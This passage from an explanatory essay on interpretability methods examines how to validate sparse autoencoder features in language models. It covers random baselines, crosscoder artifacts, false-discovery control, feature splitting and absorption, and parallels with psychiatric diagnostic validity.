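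The type of data also matters. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work on chess, in which SAEs extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained transformers than from random ones. They suggest that useful chess concepts, such as a knight fork, may not be sparse in the input the way words are.

### Dictionaries with random directions

A researcher can also keep the trained network and randomize part of the SAE. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) first tested ordinary SAEs on artificial activations, built in 100 dimensions from 3,200 known features with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, four SAE designs each explained about 71 percent of the variance. The Top-k design recovered 43 percent of the features. The other three recovered only 7 to 9 percent, nearly all of them among the most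 common.

They then trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and compared them with three baselines:

- The *frozen decoder* has random latent directions that never change, but its encoder can still learn when each latent should fire.
- The *soft-frozen decoder* lets each direction move, but only while its cosine similarity with its random starting point is at least 0.8.
- The *frozen encoder* has random encoder directions, while its firing thresholds and decoder directions can learn.

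The table shows their results for one design with about 160 active latents per token. Probing accuracy measures how well the single most relevant latent predicts a concept such as sentiment. The editing score measures whether changing latents can make the model place Paris in Japan without changing its other answers about Paris.

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing accuracy | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
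| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The soft-frozen SAE also had an average explanation score of 0.88, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained one. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match trained SAEs, and that current metrics therefore cannot show that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

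"Match" is too strong a word for some of these results. The comparison uses the best baseline for each metric, and no single baseline does well on all of them. Across two models and three layers, fully trained SAEs did significantly better on explained variance in all 30 comparisons, on probing in 21 of 30, and on editing in 20 of 30. With only three seeds per SAE, the remaining comparisons could have missed real differences.

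Some of the ties on editing also provide little evidence about the baselines. The score averages whether the target fact changed and whether other facts stayed the same, so an edit that did nothing would get 0 on the first and 1 on the second, for a score of 0.5. In a later layer of Gemma and in Llama 3 8B, even fully trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53.

The soft-frozen decoder is also only partly random. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.02 with any given feature. A direction that must keep a cosine of 0.8 with its random starting point can still turn toward a feature until their cosine is about 0.6, because $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that such a dictionary is extremely unlikely to contain a given feature's exact direction, but their calculation does not rule out a large partial match.

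The paper's results suggest that the partial match matters for editing. Raising the required cosine from 0.8 to 0.95 lowered the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68, and freezing the directions completely lowered it to 0.56. Probing accuracy barely changed, as expected, because it depends on when latents fire, which the encoder was free to learn. High probing accuracy with a frozen decoder is therefore evidence that probing does not test a latent's direction, rather than evidence that nothing was learned.

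The frozen encoder is the better control for labels, because random directions largely determine when its latents fire. About 30 percent of its latents still had explanation scores above 0.7. A latent with a score of 0.7 is therefore unremarkable, even if the average for its SAE is much higher.

Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three baselines alongside any new SAE design, using several seeds and examining the gap between them on each metric separately. A metric can pass one null control and fail another. For example, explained variance always separated trained SAEs from frozen ones, but in Heap and colleagues' experiments it did not reliably separate trained networks from random ones.

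Some metrics may be too unreliable for either use. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin audited SAEBench, the standard benchmark suite, and advised against using two of its metrics at all. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) found that, in vision models, only a few of the metrics it tested clearly separated trained SAEs from both an untrained SAE and random activations. These included two that match latents to known concepts in the images.

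### What each kind of SAE can find

A method can also shape its results by assuming how concepts are arranged. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, studied the region of activation space where each latent fires. In a standard SAE, latent $i$ fires when

$$w_i \cdot h + b_i > 0 ,$$

which is true on one side of a flat boundary. Suppose a model represents temperature along one direction, with cold at 0, warm at 1 and hot at 3. A standard latent can fire on everything above 0.5 or everything below 2, but it cannot fire on warm alone. If "warm" is a concept the model uses, no single latent in this SAE will match it. JumpReLU SAEs, which set a latent to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold, have the same limitation.

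In a top-k SAE, latents compete to be active, so the region where each one activates depends on the others and can have a more flexible shape. But the SAE uses the same number of latents for every input, as if a clinic had to give every patient exactly three diagnoses. This works badly when some concepts need more dimensions than others.

Hindupur and colleagues tested both limitations on artificial clusters of points, with each cluster standing for a concept. They scored latents by F1, which is 1 when a latent fires on every point in a concept's cluster and on no others. The best standard and JumpReLU latents reached 1 on a concept that a flat boundary could separate, but stayed below about 0.5 on a concept that a flat boundary could not separate. In another experiment, the clusters had between 6 and 126 dimensions, and a Top-k SAE explained 80 percent of a cluster's variance only when $k$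 exceeded the cluster's dimension.

They also designed an SAE called SpaDE, which gives each latent a location and activates the latents closest to the input. It scored 1 on both kinds of concept, but they built it for data with these properties. It assumes concepts lie apart from one another, and it can split one concept into several. All their experiments used mutually exclusive concepts, whereas a sentence can be both Arabic and political.

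Another assumption is that each concept is a single direction. Some language models represent the days of the week in a circle, which needs two dimensions. According to *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026), standard SAEs can capture such a shape with a group of latents that together span the space containing it. A researcher who validates latents one at a time could miss the circle.

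These differences affect results on real models too. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) applied the same procedure to three SAEs of the same size on the same layer of Gemma 2 2B, to find the latents needed to change which country the model assigns to a city. The procedure selected 12,900 latents from the standard SAE, 3,654 from one with nested dictionaries and 2,828 from the Top-k SAE. The number of "country features" found in a model therefore depends partly on which SAE is used.

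### Features that seem to belong to one model

The sparsity penalty can create a more specific illusion when researchers compare two models, such as a base model and the chat model made from it. A crosscoder, a relative of the SAE, learns one dictionary for both models. Each latent has one activation $f$ but two directions, $d^{\text{base}}$ and $d^{\text{chat}}$. If training shrinks the base direction to zero, the latent seems unique to the chat model. Earlier researchers interpreted these latents as concepts the model had learned during chat training.

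Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that many of them are not. The standard crosscoder adds this penalty for each latent:

$$\lambda f \left( \lVert d^{\text{base}} \rVert + \lVert d^{\text{chat}} \rVert \right) .$$

Suppose $f = 1$ and a concept has strength $a$ in one of the models. Training sets the length $s$ of the concept's direction in that model to minimize $(a-s)^2 + \lambda s$. The minimum is at $s = a - \lambda/2$, or at zero if that is negative. With $\lambda = 0.4$, a concept of strength 1 in the chat model gets a direction of length 0.8. If the same concept has strength 0.2 in the base model, its direction there has length zero. The latent then looks exclusive to the chat model, even though the concept is in both. Minder and colleagues call this complete shrinkage.

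They also describe latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder represents a shared concept with a separate latent for each model. A single shared latent with two directions of length 1 adds $2\lambda f$ to the penalty. Two separate latents, each with one direction of length 1, add $\lambda f$ each, for the same total. The penalty therefore does not favor the shared latent.

To detect both problems, Minder and colleagues took each supposedly chat-only latent and calculated how much of it would best fit the base model's activations:

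$$\beta^{\text{base}} = \arg\min_{\beta} \sum_x \left\lVert \beta f(x)\, d^{\text{chat}} - h^{\text{base}}(x) \right\rVert^2 .$$

They divided this by the same quantity for the chat model. A ratio near 0 means the latent really is specific to the chat model, while a ratio near 1 means both models contain it equally. The test detects shrinkage when applied to the crosscoder's reconstruction error and decoupling when applied to its reconstruction.

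The standard crosscoder trained on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B had 3,176 chat-only latents, most of which failed this test. Minder and colleagues then trained a crosscoder without the penalty, keeping only the most active latents across a batch of text. Splitting a concept into two latents now uses up two of the limited number of active latents, so training favors one shared latent. Most of the new crosscoder's chat-only latents passed, including latents for false statements by the user and for questions about the model's own emotions.

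The surviving latents also affected behaviour. Minder and colleagues added latents to the base model's activations and ran the result through the rest of the chat model. In the new crosscoder, the half of the latents that looked most chat-specific removed 50 percent of the difference in predictions near the start of a reply, compared with 6 percent for the other half. In the standard crosscoder, ranking latents by the lengths of their directions did not identify the important ones, but ranking them by the new test did, so some of its chat-only latents were genuine. Neither crosscoder can show whether chat training created a concept or only changed when an existing one is active.

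### Testing thousands of latents at once

Even a sound test produces false discoveries if researchers apply it to enough latents. Suppose someone looking for a "deception" feature tests 10,000 latents at the 5 percent level, and none of them is related to deception. Each has a 5 percent chance of passing, so about 500 will pass.

Most of the latents that pass the test can be irrelevant even when some of the 10,000 are relevant. If 100 are relevant and the test detects 80 of them, the other 9,900 produce about 495 false discoveries, so about 86 percent of the latents that pass are irrelevant.

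The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each latent must pass at the 0.0005 percent level. This makes even one false discovery unlikely, but it can miss many weak effects. A less strict approach controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of selected latents that are irrelevant.

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, does this with a statistical method called model-X knockoffs. He used an SAE with 32,768 latents on Pythia 70M and 4,096 sentences from film reviews, each labelled positive or negative. He kept the 512 latents with the highest average activation, then proceeded as follows:

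1. For each latent, create a knockoff, an artificial variable that has the same correlations with the other latents. The procedure never looks at the sentiment labels, so a knockoff can tell us nothing about sentiment that the real latents do not.
2. Train one classifier to predict sentiment from all 512 latents and all 512 knockoffs. Its penalty on large weights pushes many of them to zero.
3. Subtract the size of each knockoff's weight from the size of its latent's weight: $W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde{\beta}_j|$.
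4. Find the smallest threshold $t$ for which

$$\frac{1 + \text{number of latents with } W_j \le -t}{\text{number of latents with } W_j \ge t} \le 0.1 ,$$

and select the latents with $W_j \ge t$.

The method works because an irrelevant latent and its knockoff are interchangeable, so its $W_j$ is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of latents far below zero therefore estimates how many irrelevant ones are equally far above it. Enkhbayar's threshold was 0.158, and 129 latents passed. For the ratio to stay within 0.1, at most 11 latents could have had values of −0.158 or lower.

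The guarantee holds on average over many repetitions, so more than 10 percent of these 129 could be false. It also requires knockoffs that follow the true distribution of the latents. Enkhbayar drew them from a Gaussian distribution, which includes negative values, but SAE latents are never negative and are often exactly zero, so the true error rate could be higher than 10 percent.

### What "real" means in the knockoff test

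Here a latent is real if it carries information about the sentiment label that the other 511 latents do not. This definition is much narrower than the title suggests. A latent that perfectly detects Arabic would not count as real when tested on English film reviews. If two latents always fired together in the same proportion, neither would count as real, because both would carry the same information.

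The 75 percent of latents that failed the test could be useful for other tasks or have effects too weak to detect, so the test does not support Enkhbayar's description of them as noise or spurious correlations. He also calls latents with strongly negative values misleading, although under this method some irrelevant latents should have negative values by chance.

Passing is also limited evidence. The labels describe the reviews, so the test doesn't check whether the model uses a latent, and an arbitrary cut along a continuum could pass. A latent from a random network could pass too. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports that a simple classifier predicted the sentiment of film reviews better than chance from the activations of a completely randomized language model. A latent that fires on the word "awful" helps predict sentiment whether or not the network has learned anything.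 To claim that training produced the feature, a researcher would have to run the same selection on a randomized copy of the network and show that it finds no equivalent feature.

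## Separating the feature from its neighbours

A latent that reflects something the network learned may still have no clear boundary with the latents around it. If an SAE has one latent for sarcasm and another for irony, the model may represent the two separately, or the SAE may have split a single feature into two latents. Robins and Guze used exclusion criteria for the equivalent step in psychiatry, delimitation from other disorders.

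### The zone of rarity

Exclusion criteria presuppose separate illnesses to exclude. Kendell and Jablensky (2003), in *Distinguishing Between the Validity and Utility of Psychiatric Diagnoses*, objected that Robins and Guze had never considered whether disorders might merge into one another. Robins and Guze thought that a higher rate of the same disorder among patients' relatives strongly indicated a valid illness, but continuous variation would produce the same finding. When Robins and Guze failed to predict outcomes perfectly, they concluded that their criteria needed refining, but refinement would not help if patients with good and poor prognoses lie on a continuum.

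Kendell and Jablensky proposed a stricter standard for diagnoses defined by symptoms. Such a diagnosis is valid only if a zone of rarity separates it from neighbouring disorders and from normality, meaning that few people have symptoms in between. A few intermediate cases don't invalidate the diagnosis. For example, some people have the extra chromosome of Down's syndrome in only some of their cells, but they are rare compared with those who have the full syndrome.

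By 2003, most searches for zones between psychiatric syndromes, where few patients have intermediate symptoms, had failed, although Kendell and Jablensky thought researchers had done too few studies of the right kind. They concluded that most diagnoses, including schizophrenia, could not yet count as valid, even though many were very useful. Their definition does not allow a diagnosis to be partly valid, but a diagnosis can be more or less useful depending on who uses it.

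They also counted a diagnosis as valid if it is defined by something more fundamental than symptoms, such as a gene or a kind of tissue damage, and differs clearly from others at that level. Its symptoms can overlap with those of other diseases. Tuberculosis and lung cancer can look almost identical in a patient, but only tuberculosis involves the tubercle bacillus. Doctors do not need to know the whole cause. Pathologists could recognize Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease from the appearance of brain tissue before anyone suspected that abnormal proteins cause it.

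This other route suits features better, because researchers can look at the weights as well as the "symptoms". Sarcasm and irony could be separate features even if many passages activate both latents, as long as different weights write them or different components read them. This route also fits the view of features as clusters of properties, which can have fuzzy edges. A gap between two latents' activations would still be useful evidence, especially when nobody has traced the weights.

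### A large difference without a boundary

An arbitrary boundary can easily produce a category whose members differ from everyone else in some important way, yet researchers often defend a category by showing such a difference.

Suppose the severity of an illness follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Severity correlates 0.5 with how badly patients are doing a year later. A researcher divides the patients at the median and calls the halves the "mild type" and the "severe type". The upper half of a normal distribution has a mean of $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 0.80, and the lower half has a mean of −0.80. The expected difference in outcome is therefore

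$$0.5 \times 2\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.80$$

standard deviations. Psychologists conventionally call a difference of this size large, and a study with 100 patients in each half would almost certainly detect it. But there are no types in these data, because the researcher could have cut anywhere.

Two patients on either side of the median, with severities of 0.1 and −0.1, differ in expected outcome by only 0.1 standard deviations. If the median separated two distinct types, outcomes would probably jump there. Plotting outcome against severity would reveal such a jump, so it is more informative than comparing the two halves.

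The same mistake is easy to make with a latent. Suppose a model represents how formal a text is on a continuous scale, and a "formal writing" latent fires above some point on it. Wherever that point is, text on which the latent fires will differ from other text in vocabulary, subject and the model's predictions. To look for a boundary, a researcher can plot the model's behaviour against the activations' dot product with the latent's direction, including values too low for the latent to fire.

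A latent's own activations are a poor guide to whether the feature is separate from its neighbours. In a JumpReLU SAE, a histogram of a latent's activations always has an empty stretch between zero and the learned threshold. This gap looks like a zone of rarity, but it appears because the SAE sets every value below the threshold to zero.

### Statistical tests for categories

Paul Meehl, who had helped to introduce construct validity, later worked with colleagues on taxometric analysis, a family of methods for testing whether measurements reflect a category or a dimension. One of these methods is MAMBAC ("mean above minus below a cut"). The researcher sorts people by one symptom, cuts the list at many different points, and at each cut compares the average level of another symptom in the people above and below it. If there are two groups, the difference peaks near the boundary, where a cut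 mixes the groups least, whereas on a continuum it is smallest in the middle. In the example above, the difference is 0.80 for a cut at the median and 1.21 for a cut two standard deviations above the mean.

Real curves are often hard to read by eye. Since 2007, researchers have simulated two comparison datasets, one with categories and one without, and measured which produces curves closer to the real ones. The resulting index runs from 0 to 1. Values above 0.55 favour a category, values below 0.45 favour a dimension, and values in between are ambiguous.

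*Dimensions over categories* (Haslam, McGrath and colleagues, 2020) combined 317 findings that used this index. About 76 percent favoured a dimension, 17 percent a category, and 8 percent were ambiguous. None of the 17 areas it covered clearly favoured categories overall, and psychiatric conditions were not significantly more categorical than ordinary differences between people. The few plausible categories included autism, problem gambling and alcohol use disorder, each independently replicated once.

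Studies without the simulated comparisons favoured categories 58 percent of the time. For schizotypy, a group of traits related to schizophrenia, Haslam and colleagues found that 29 of the 33 findings without the index favoured a category, but only one of the 11 findings with it did. Much of the earlier evidence for categories was therefore probably a product of the method.

Sampling can also make a dimension look like a category. *Categories or dimensions?* (Toffalini, Calderan and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 taxometric studies of autism, ADHD, dyslexia and language impairment. Studies of ADHD and language impairment as whole disorders consistently favoured dimensions, while studies of autism mostly favoured a category. But the autism studies had all, to some degree, combined groups recruited or selected in different ways. Across all the conditions, 65 percent of analyses with evident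 or suspected mixing of this kind found a category, compared with 15 percent of the rest.

To show how this happens, Toffalini and colleagues simulated a trait that varied continuously. Each mixed sample combined 1,000 simulated people from the general population with 1,000 from the top 1 percent. Although no category existed, the index had a median of 0.88 and never fell below 0.80 in 1,000 runs. When all 2,000 people came from the general population, the median was 0.47. A standard clustering method also wrongly found two groups in the mixed samples, but found only one in the others.

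Interpretability researchers often build test sets from passages that clearly contain a concept and passages that clearly don't. Activations on such a set may form two separate groups because the set leaves out borderline passages. A test for a boundary needs ordinary text, or at least borderline passages in realistic proportions.

A feature could also be a hybrid of a category and a dimension. For example, a model might distinguish sharply between Arabic and other languages but represent degrees of formality within Arabic. *Probing the overarching continuum theory* repeats a warning from Borsboom and colleagues that common methods leave out hybrids and treat evidence against a category as evidence for a dimension, and vice versa.

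### How splitting and absorption happen

In SAEs, misplaced boundaries between features are a more common problem than missing ones. In feature splitting, a broad latent is replaced by narrower ones that together cover roughly the same inputs. In feature absorption, the broad latent remains but fails to fire on some of the inputs it should cover. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named this problem in *A is for Absorption* and studied it using the task of identifying a word's first letter.

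Suppose a model represents "starts with S" along a direction $s$ and the word "short" along a perpendicular direction $w$, each with length and strength 1. On the word "short" both are present, so the activations are $s + w$. An SAE can divide this sum in many ways:

$$s + w = (1-\mu)\,s + (w + \mu s).$$

Here $\mu$ is the share of "starts with S" that moves into the latent for "short". The reconstruction is perfect for any $\mu$ between 0 and 1, but the sparsity penalty depends on $\mu$. Because the SAE's directions must have length one, the "short" latent must have a strength of $\sqrt{1+\mu^2}$, and total activity is $(1-\mu)+\sqrt{1+\mu^2}$. That is 2 when $\mu = 0$, about 1.62 when $\mu = 0.5$ and about 1.41 when $\mu = 1$.

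Training therefore pushes $\mu$ towards 1, where the "starts with S" latent does not fire on "short" at all. Its encoder can do this with the direction $s - w$, which gives 1 on other words that start with S and 0 on "short". The latent's activations on those other words don't change, so it would look perfect to a researcher who checks only its top examples.

Chanin and colleagues confirmed this in a small experiment with four known features and four latents. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature occurred only together with a second, more general one, the general feature's latent stopped firing whenever the specific feature was present, and the direction of the specific feature's latent became a mixture of both features' directions.

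They then found the same thing in Gemma 2 2B. One latent seemed to detect words starting with S, with an F1 score of 0.81, but it did not fire on "short". A latent for the word "short" fired instead. Its direction had a cosine of only 0.12 with a linear probe (a simple classifier trained directly on the activations) for the letter S. This was about a fifth of the first latent's cosine, but the "short" latent fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of the S direction.

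To check that this contribution mattered, Chanin and colleagues removed the "short" latent on that word, which greatly reduced the model's preference for the correct letter. When they first took the S component out of the latent's direction, removing the rest of the latent had no significant effect. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and changing an SAE's size or sparsity did not solve the problem.

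Splitting is often less harmful. One of the SAEs had separate latents for words starting with a capital L and words starting with a small l, and either way of grouping the words could be useful. Chanin and colleagues detected splits by training a classifier on the best latent, then on the best two, and so on. If adding a latent greatly improves the classifier, that suggests the concept is split between the latents.

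A similar check can help when someone wants to use a latent as a detector. A "deception" latent might miss white lies because a more specific latent has absorbed them. To test this, the researcher would train a probe on labelled examples, collect the cases that the probe catches and the latent misses, and look for other active latents whose directions have a component along the probe. If removing that component changes the model's behaviour, the model was using the feature, and the SAE had represented it in those other latents. The "deception" latent is still a poor detector, but its misses are not evidence that the model lacks a general representation of deception.

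### Hierarchies that SAEs cannot keep

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, proves that the standard sparsity penalty makes this kind of failure unavoidable, at least in an idealized SAE whose encoder always finds the best activations. Let $\theta$ be the angle between the directions of two latents. For any locally optimal dictionary, $-\cos\theta$ must lie between the lowest and highest values of

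$$\frac{z_2}{\bar z_2} - 1$$

on inputs where latent 1 is off, where $\bar z_2$ is latent 2's average activation.

Now let latent 1 be "starts with S" and latent 2 be "short". Whenever "starts with S" is off, "short" is off too, so the only possible value is −1. That would require $\cos\theta = 1$, so the two latents would have the same direction. A general latent and a specific one therefore cannot both keep their natural meanings if their directions differ. After absorption, the condition is easy to meet because each latent sometimes fires without the other.

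If an SAE has latents for digits, letters and other characters in a type of encoded text, but none for that encoding in general, this does not show that the network lacks the general concept, because the SAE would have split the concept up even if the network had it. *C²R* (2026) attributes splitting and absorption to training that measures sparsity on each input separately. It adds a penalty that encourages consistent choices of latents across a batch, which reduced both problems without making reconstruction worse.

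Other SAE designs try to build in hierarchies. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) compared six SAE designs on three image encoders in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* For most designs, they linked a general latent (the parent) to a specific one (the child) if the parent usually fired whenever the child did. They then tested whether the child was more specific than its parent, whether latents under the same parent were similar, and whether parents and children fired with consistent strengths.

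About a third of the latents in an ordinary Top-k SAE fitted into such a hierarchy, mostly with only two levels. The meanings were sensible, but when parent and child were both active, a stronger child often went with a weaker parent. Grandien and colleagues call this soft absorption, which corresponds to a $\mu$ between 0 and 1 in the equation above. Their rule for linking latents excluded pairs in which the parent was often inactive, so the results understate how often complete absorption occurs.

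Forcing a hierarchy on the SAE did not solve the problem. In the one design with an explicit hierarchy, parents and children fired together reliably, but the children were usually no more specific than their parents. The deepest hierarchies came from a design with nested levels of sparsity. On an image encoder, it put roosters, hens and eggs under chickens, and put both chickens and angels under birds. It also grouped swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiard tables under "pool". The pool group reflects a shared English word more than anything in the pictures, but the encoder was trained with captions, so it may still use that group.

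### No single correct dictionary

If both splitting and absorption depend on the SAE's settings, researchers need to know whether any setting gives the right features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) define canonical units as a set that is unique, complete and atomic (its members do not break down further). They test completeness and atomicity separately.

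To test whether smaller SAEs are complete, the researchers trained eight SAEs on GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and added latents from larger SAEs to smaller ones. If adding a latent improved the reconstruction, it carried information that the smaller SAE had missed. If it made the reconstruction worse, the smaller SAE already represented that information, and the researchers could swap the new latent in for its counterparts. They found many latents of both kinds, so smaller SAEs are incomplete as well as coarser. For example, the SAE with 1,536 latents had one for the phrase "make sure", but the closest directions in the 768-latent SAE had cosine similarities of only about 0.3 with it.

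One test of atomicity used a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, trained on the directions of the first. It had 2,304 latents and rebuilt each of 49,152 directions from about four of them on average. The direction for "Einstein" broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of the parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent from five options 73 percent of the time, against 20 percent by chance.

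An SAE will find parts in almost any collection of directions, so the decomposition alone proves little. The parts' close resemblance to latents in ordinary SAEs of similar size is better evidence. Replacing each part with the nearest such latent and retraining the encoder made the reconstruction only slightly worse. But the meta-SAE explained only 55 percent of the variance in the directions, and the unexplained part of the "Einstein" direction could be specific to Einstein.

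Leask and colleagues conclude that simply training larger SAEs is unlikely to produce canonical units, and that researchers should choose a dictionary size to suit the task. Kendell and Jablensky similarly wrote that when several definitions of a disorder pick out overlapping but different groups of patients, one should suspect that the disorder has no natural boundary. SAEs of different sizes are rival definitions of this kind. But all of Leask and colleagues' GPT-2 SAEs used about 35 to 44 active latents per token, so their results don't show what happens when the number of active latents grows with the dictionary.

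### The atomic theory

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that large enough SAEs do approach a single correct set of features. Their theory starts from one postulate. For every input $x$, the model's representation is

$$f(x) = A\,z(x),$$

where the columns of $A$ are $M$ atomic directions and $z(x)$ lists their strengths. No strength is negative, and at most $K$ of them are above zero for any input. The directions must also satisfy

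$$\lVert A v\rVert \ge \gamma \lVert v\rVert$$

for some fixed $\gamma > 0$ and every $v$ with at most $2K$ non-zero entries. Like the earlier condition on a dictionary's spark, this guarantees that no point has two different descriptions with $K$ atoms each, because subtracting one from the other would give a non-zero $v$ with $Av = 0$.

The uniqueness theorem compares this dictionary with every other one that describes the model exactly and meets the same condition on its directions. No alternative can use fewer than $K$ directions per input. An alternative with fewer than $M$ directions in total must sometimes use at least $2K$ per input, and one with the same $M$ and $K$ must be the same dictionary in a different order. Suppose someone invents the word "sidewalktree" because the only tree they usually see stands beside a sidewalk. The word saves space until they need to describe a tree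 in a forest, which takes an extra word to cancel the sidewalk.

The theorem assumes that atoms exist. It also requires every combination of $K$ atoms to occur, with enough variety in their strengths. This second condition fails for "starts with S" and "short", because "short" never occurs without "starts with S". It also fails for any two properties that exclude each other. Peng and colleagues therefore prove a separate result for hierarchies, which guarantees that latents fire on almost the right inputs but does not guarantee that they have the right directions.

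Real dictionaries are probably smaller than $M$, so the theory needs a link to SAEs that researchers can actually train. This is the recovery principle. Let $p_i$ be the share of inputs on which atom $i$ is active, and let $T(m)$ be the sum of these shares for all atoms except the $m$ most common. A good enough dictionary with $m$ latents and the right sparsity recovers atom $i$ whenever

$$p_i \ge C\,T(m)$$

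for a constant $C$. As the dictionary grows, $T(m)$ shrinks, and the SAE recovers more of the list, starting with the most common atoms. The guarantee is weak. If the frequency of the $i$th most common atom is proportional to $1/i^2$, a dictionary 100 times larger guarantees only about ten times as many atoms. In simulations, SAEs recovered many more than the guaranteed number.

### Three predictions and their results

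*Tree SAE* (2026) repeats the usual view that splitting gets worse as an SAE gets larger. If the atomic theory is right, many latents should persist in every larger dictionary, SAEs trained on different text should share latents for concepts common to both, and general latents lost to splitting should return once the dictionary is large enough.

Peng and colleagues tested this on two embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, which turn a text into a list of numbers for comparison with other texts. They trained Top-k SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents and counted two latents as a match when their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In the SAEs with 4,096 latents, 73 percent of latents on the first model and 69 percent on the second had a match at all five larger sizes. When they compared activations instead of directions, the shares were 60 and 66 percent.

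To test the second prediction, they trained SAEs on five different collections of text. Any two of the SAEs shared between 26 and 59 percent of their directions. When they used principal component analysis instead, which finds the directions of greatest variation, any two collections shared at most 15 percent and usually close to none. Similar overall variation in the texts therefore does not fully explain the matches between SAEs.

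For the third, they looked for the best single latent for each category in three hierarchies: the first letters of a text, places and species. At every level, the average score was highest in one of the two largest dictionaries. As an example, the table shows what share of texts with each of four two-letter beginnings activated the latent for texts starting with "a".

| Latents in the dictionary | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
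|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| 2,048 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 131,072 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

In the middle row, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" fire in place of the general latent on most of the words it should cover, as in Chanin and colleagues' experiments. In the largest dictionary, the general latent again fires on almost all the words it should cover, and the specific latents are still there.

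Peng and colleagues explain this with "molecules", latents that combine several atoms. If the atoms are "pet", "dog" and "cat", an SAE with only one latent for them does best to learn roughly "pet". With two latents, the best choices are "pet and dog" and "pet and cat", and the general latent disappears. With three, the SAE can give each atom its own latent. On this account, the "Einstein" latent would be a molecule, and its parts would separate in an SAE with enough capacity.

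The returning latents are weaker evidence than they seem, because the number of active latents per input also rose with dictionary size, from 32 in the smallest SAEs to 128 in the largest. When Peng and colleagues gave the smaller SAEs as many active latents as the largest, the general latent no longer disappeared. They suggest that overly strict sparsity may be the main cause of splitting, and that dictionary size may matter less than researchers had thought.

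This also helps reconcile the theory with Dorrell's proof. Dorrell's SAE penalises every unit of activity, so merging "starts with S" into "short" always reduces the penalty, however large the dictionary. A Top-k SAE has no such penalty as long as it stays within its limit, so merging them helps less when the limit is high enough. Peng and colleagues also assume that a specific feature can be stronger than the general one. Moving all of the general feature into the specific latent, as in the earlier equation with $\mu = 1$, would then sometimes require a negative strength, which the SAE does not allow.

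Researchers do not know $K$ for a real model, and they cannot simply set the limit very high, because SAEs with more active latents agreed less between seeds in the Pythia experiments described earlier. The overlap between related directions may help guide the choice, since molecules that share an atom should point in similar directions. Among latents for first letters in the Gemini embeddings, the median cosine similarity fell from 0.144 with about 32,000 latents to 0.008 with 131,072.

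Embedding models are also a limited test. They produce one summary of a text, while the residual stream of a chat model changes from layer to layer and holds the information the model uses to predict the next token. Peng and colleagues say the theory still needs testing there. Persistent latents also may not be atoms, since SAEs of every size could merge the same two concepts. When the researchers broke smaller SAEs' latents into atoms, they used the largest SAE's latents as stand-ins for the atoms, so that analysis cannot show whether those latents break down further.

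Given these results, retraining at several sizes and several sparsity levels is a more useful test of an "Arabic text" latent than varying either alone. If a general latent vanishes under strict sparsity and returns under looser sparsity, the strict limit probably caused it to vanish. If it never returns, and probes find nothing that the dialects share, the case for a general feature is much weaker.

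### Units larger than a latent

The right unit to test may also be a group of latents. Some models, for example, represent the days of the week as a circle. Each latent may fire on one stretch of such a curve, with no zone of rarity between neighbouring stretches. The boundary between two latents is then arbitrary, like the boundary between mild and moderate severity. A researcher can still test whether the whole curve is separate from everything else.

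Peng and colleagues reply that a curve does not rule out atoms. For example, atoms for early, middle and late January could have perpendicular directions and activations that overlap in time. As the month progresses, one activation falls while the next rises, so the weighted sum of the atoms traces a smooth path. Small sets of latents in their SAEs reproduced such shapes for dates and colours. The shape alone therefore doesn't show whether there are three features or one curved feature. Testing what later components respond to could help. The curve is the better unit if they use the position along it, for example to count days forward, while the separate latents are better if each component responds to only one of them.

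Other groups consist of latents that fire together without forming a curve. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) calls such a group a feature family. In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) used a handful of prompts to find groups for concepts, such as a particular country, and for relations, such as "capital city of". The groups captured these concepts and relations more completely than single latents did, and were still specific to them. Most concept groups appeared from the first layer onwards, while the more abstract relation groups were mostly in later layers.

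Grouping latents can correct for splitting and absorption, since a group can include both the "starts with S" latent and the specific latents that fire in its place on some words. But it can also join latents that fire together only because of the choice of text, such as those for Arabic and for political news, so the prompts used to find a group should include each feature without the other.

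## Intervening on the feature

Latents that fire together may still affect the model's output differently, and some may not affect it at all. Researchers test this by changing a latent's activation and observing the output. Among psychiatry's methods for validating diagnoses, this resembles checking response to treatment more than laboratory study.

### Ablation and steering

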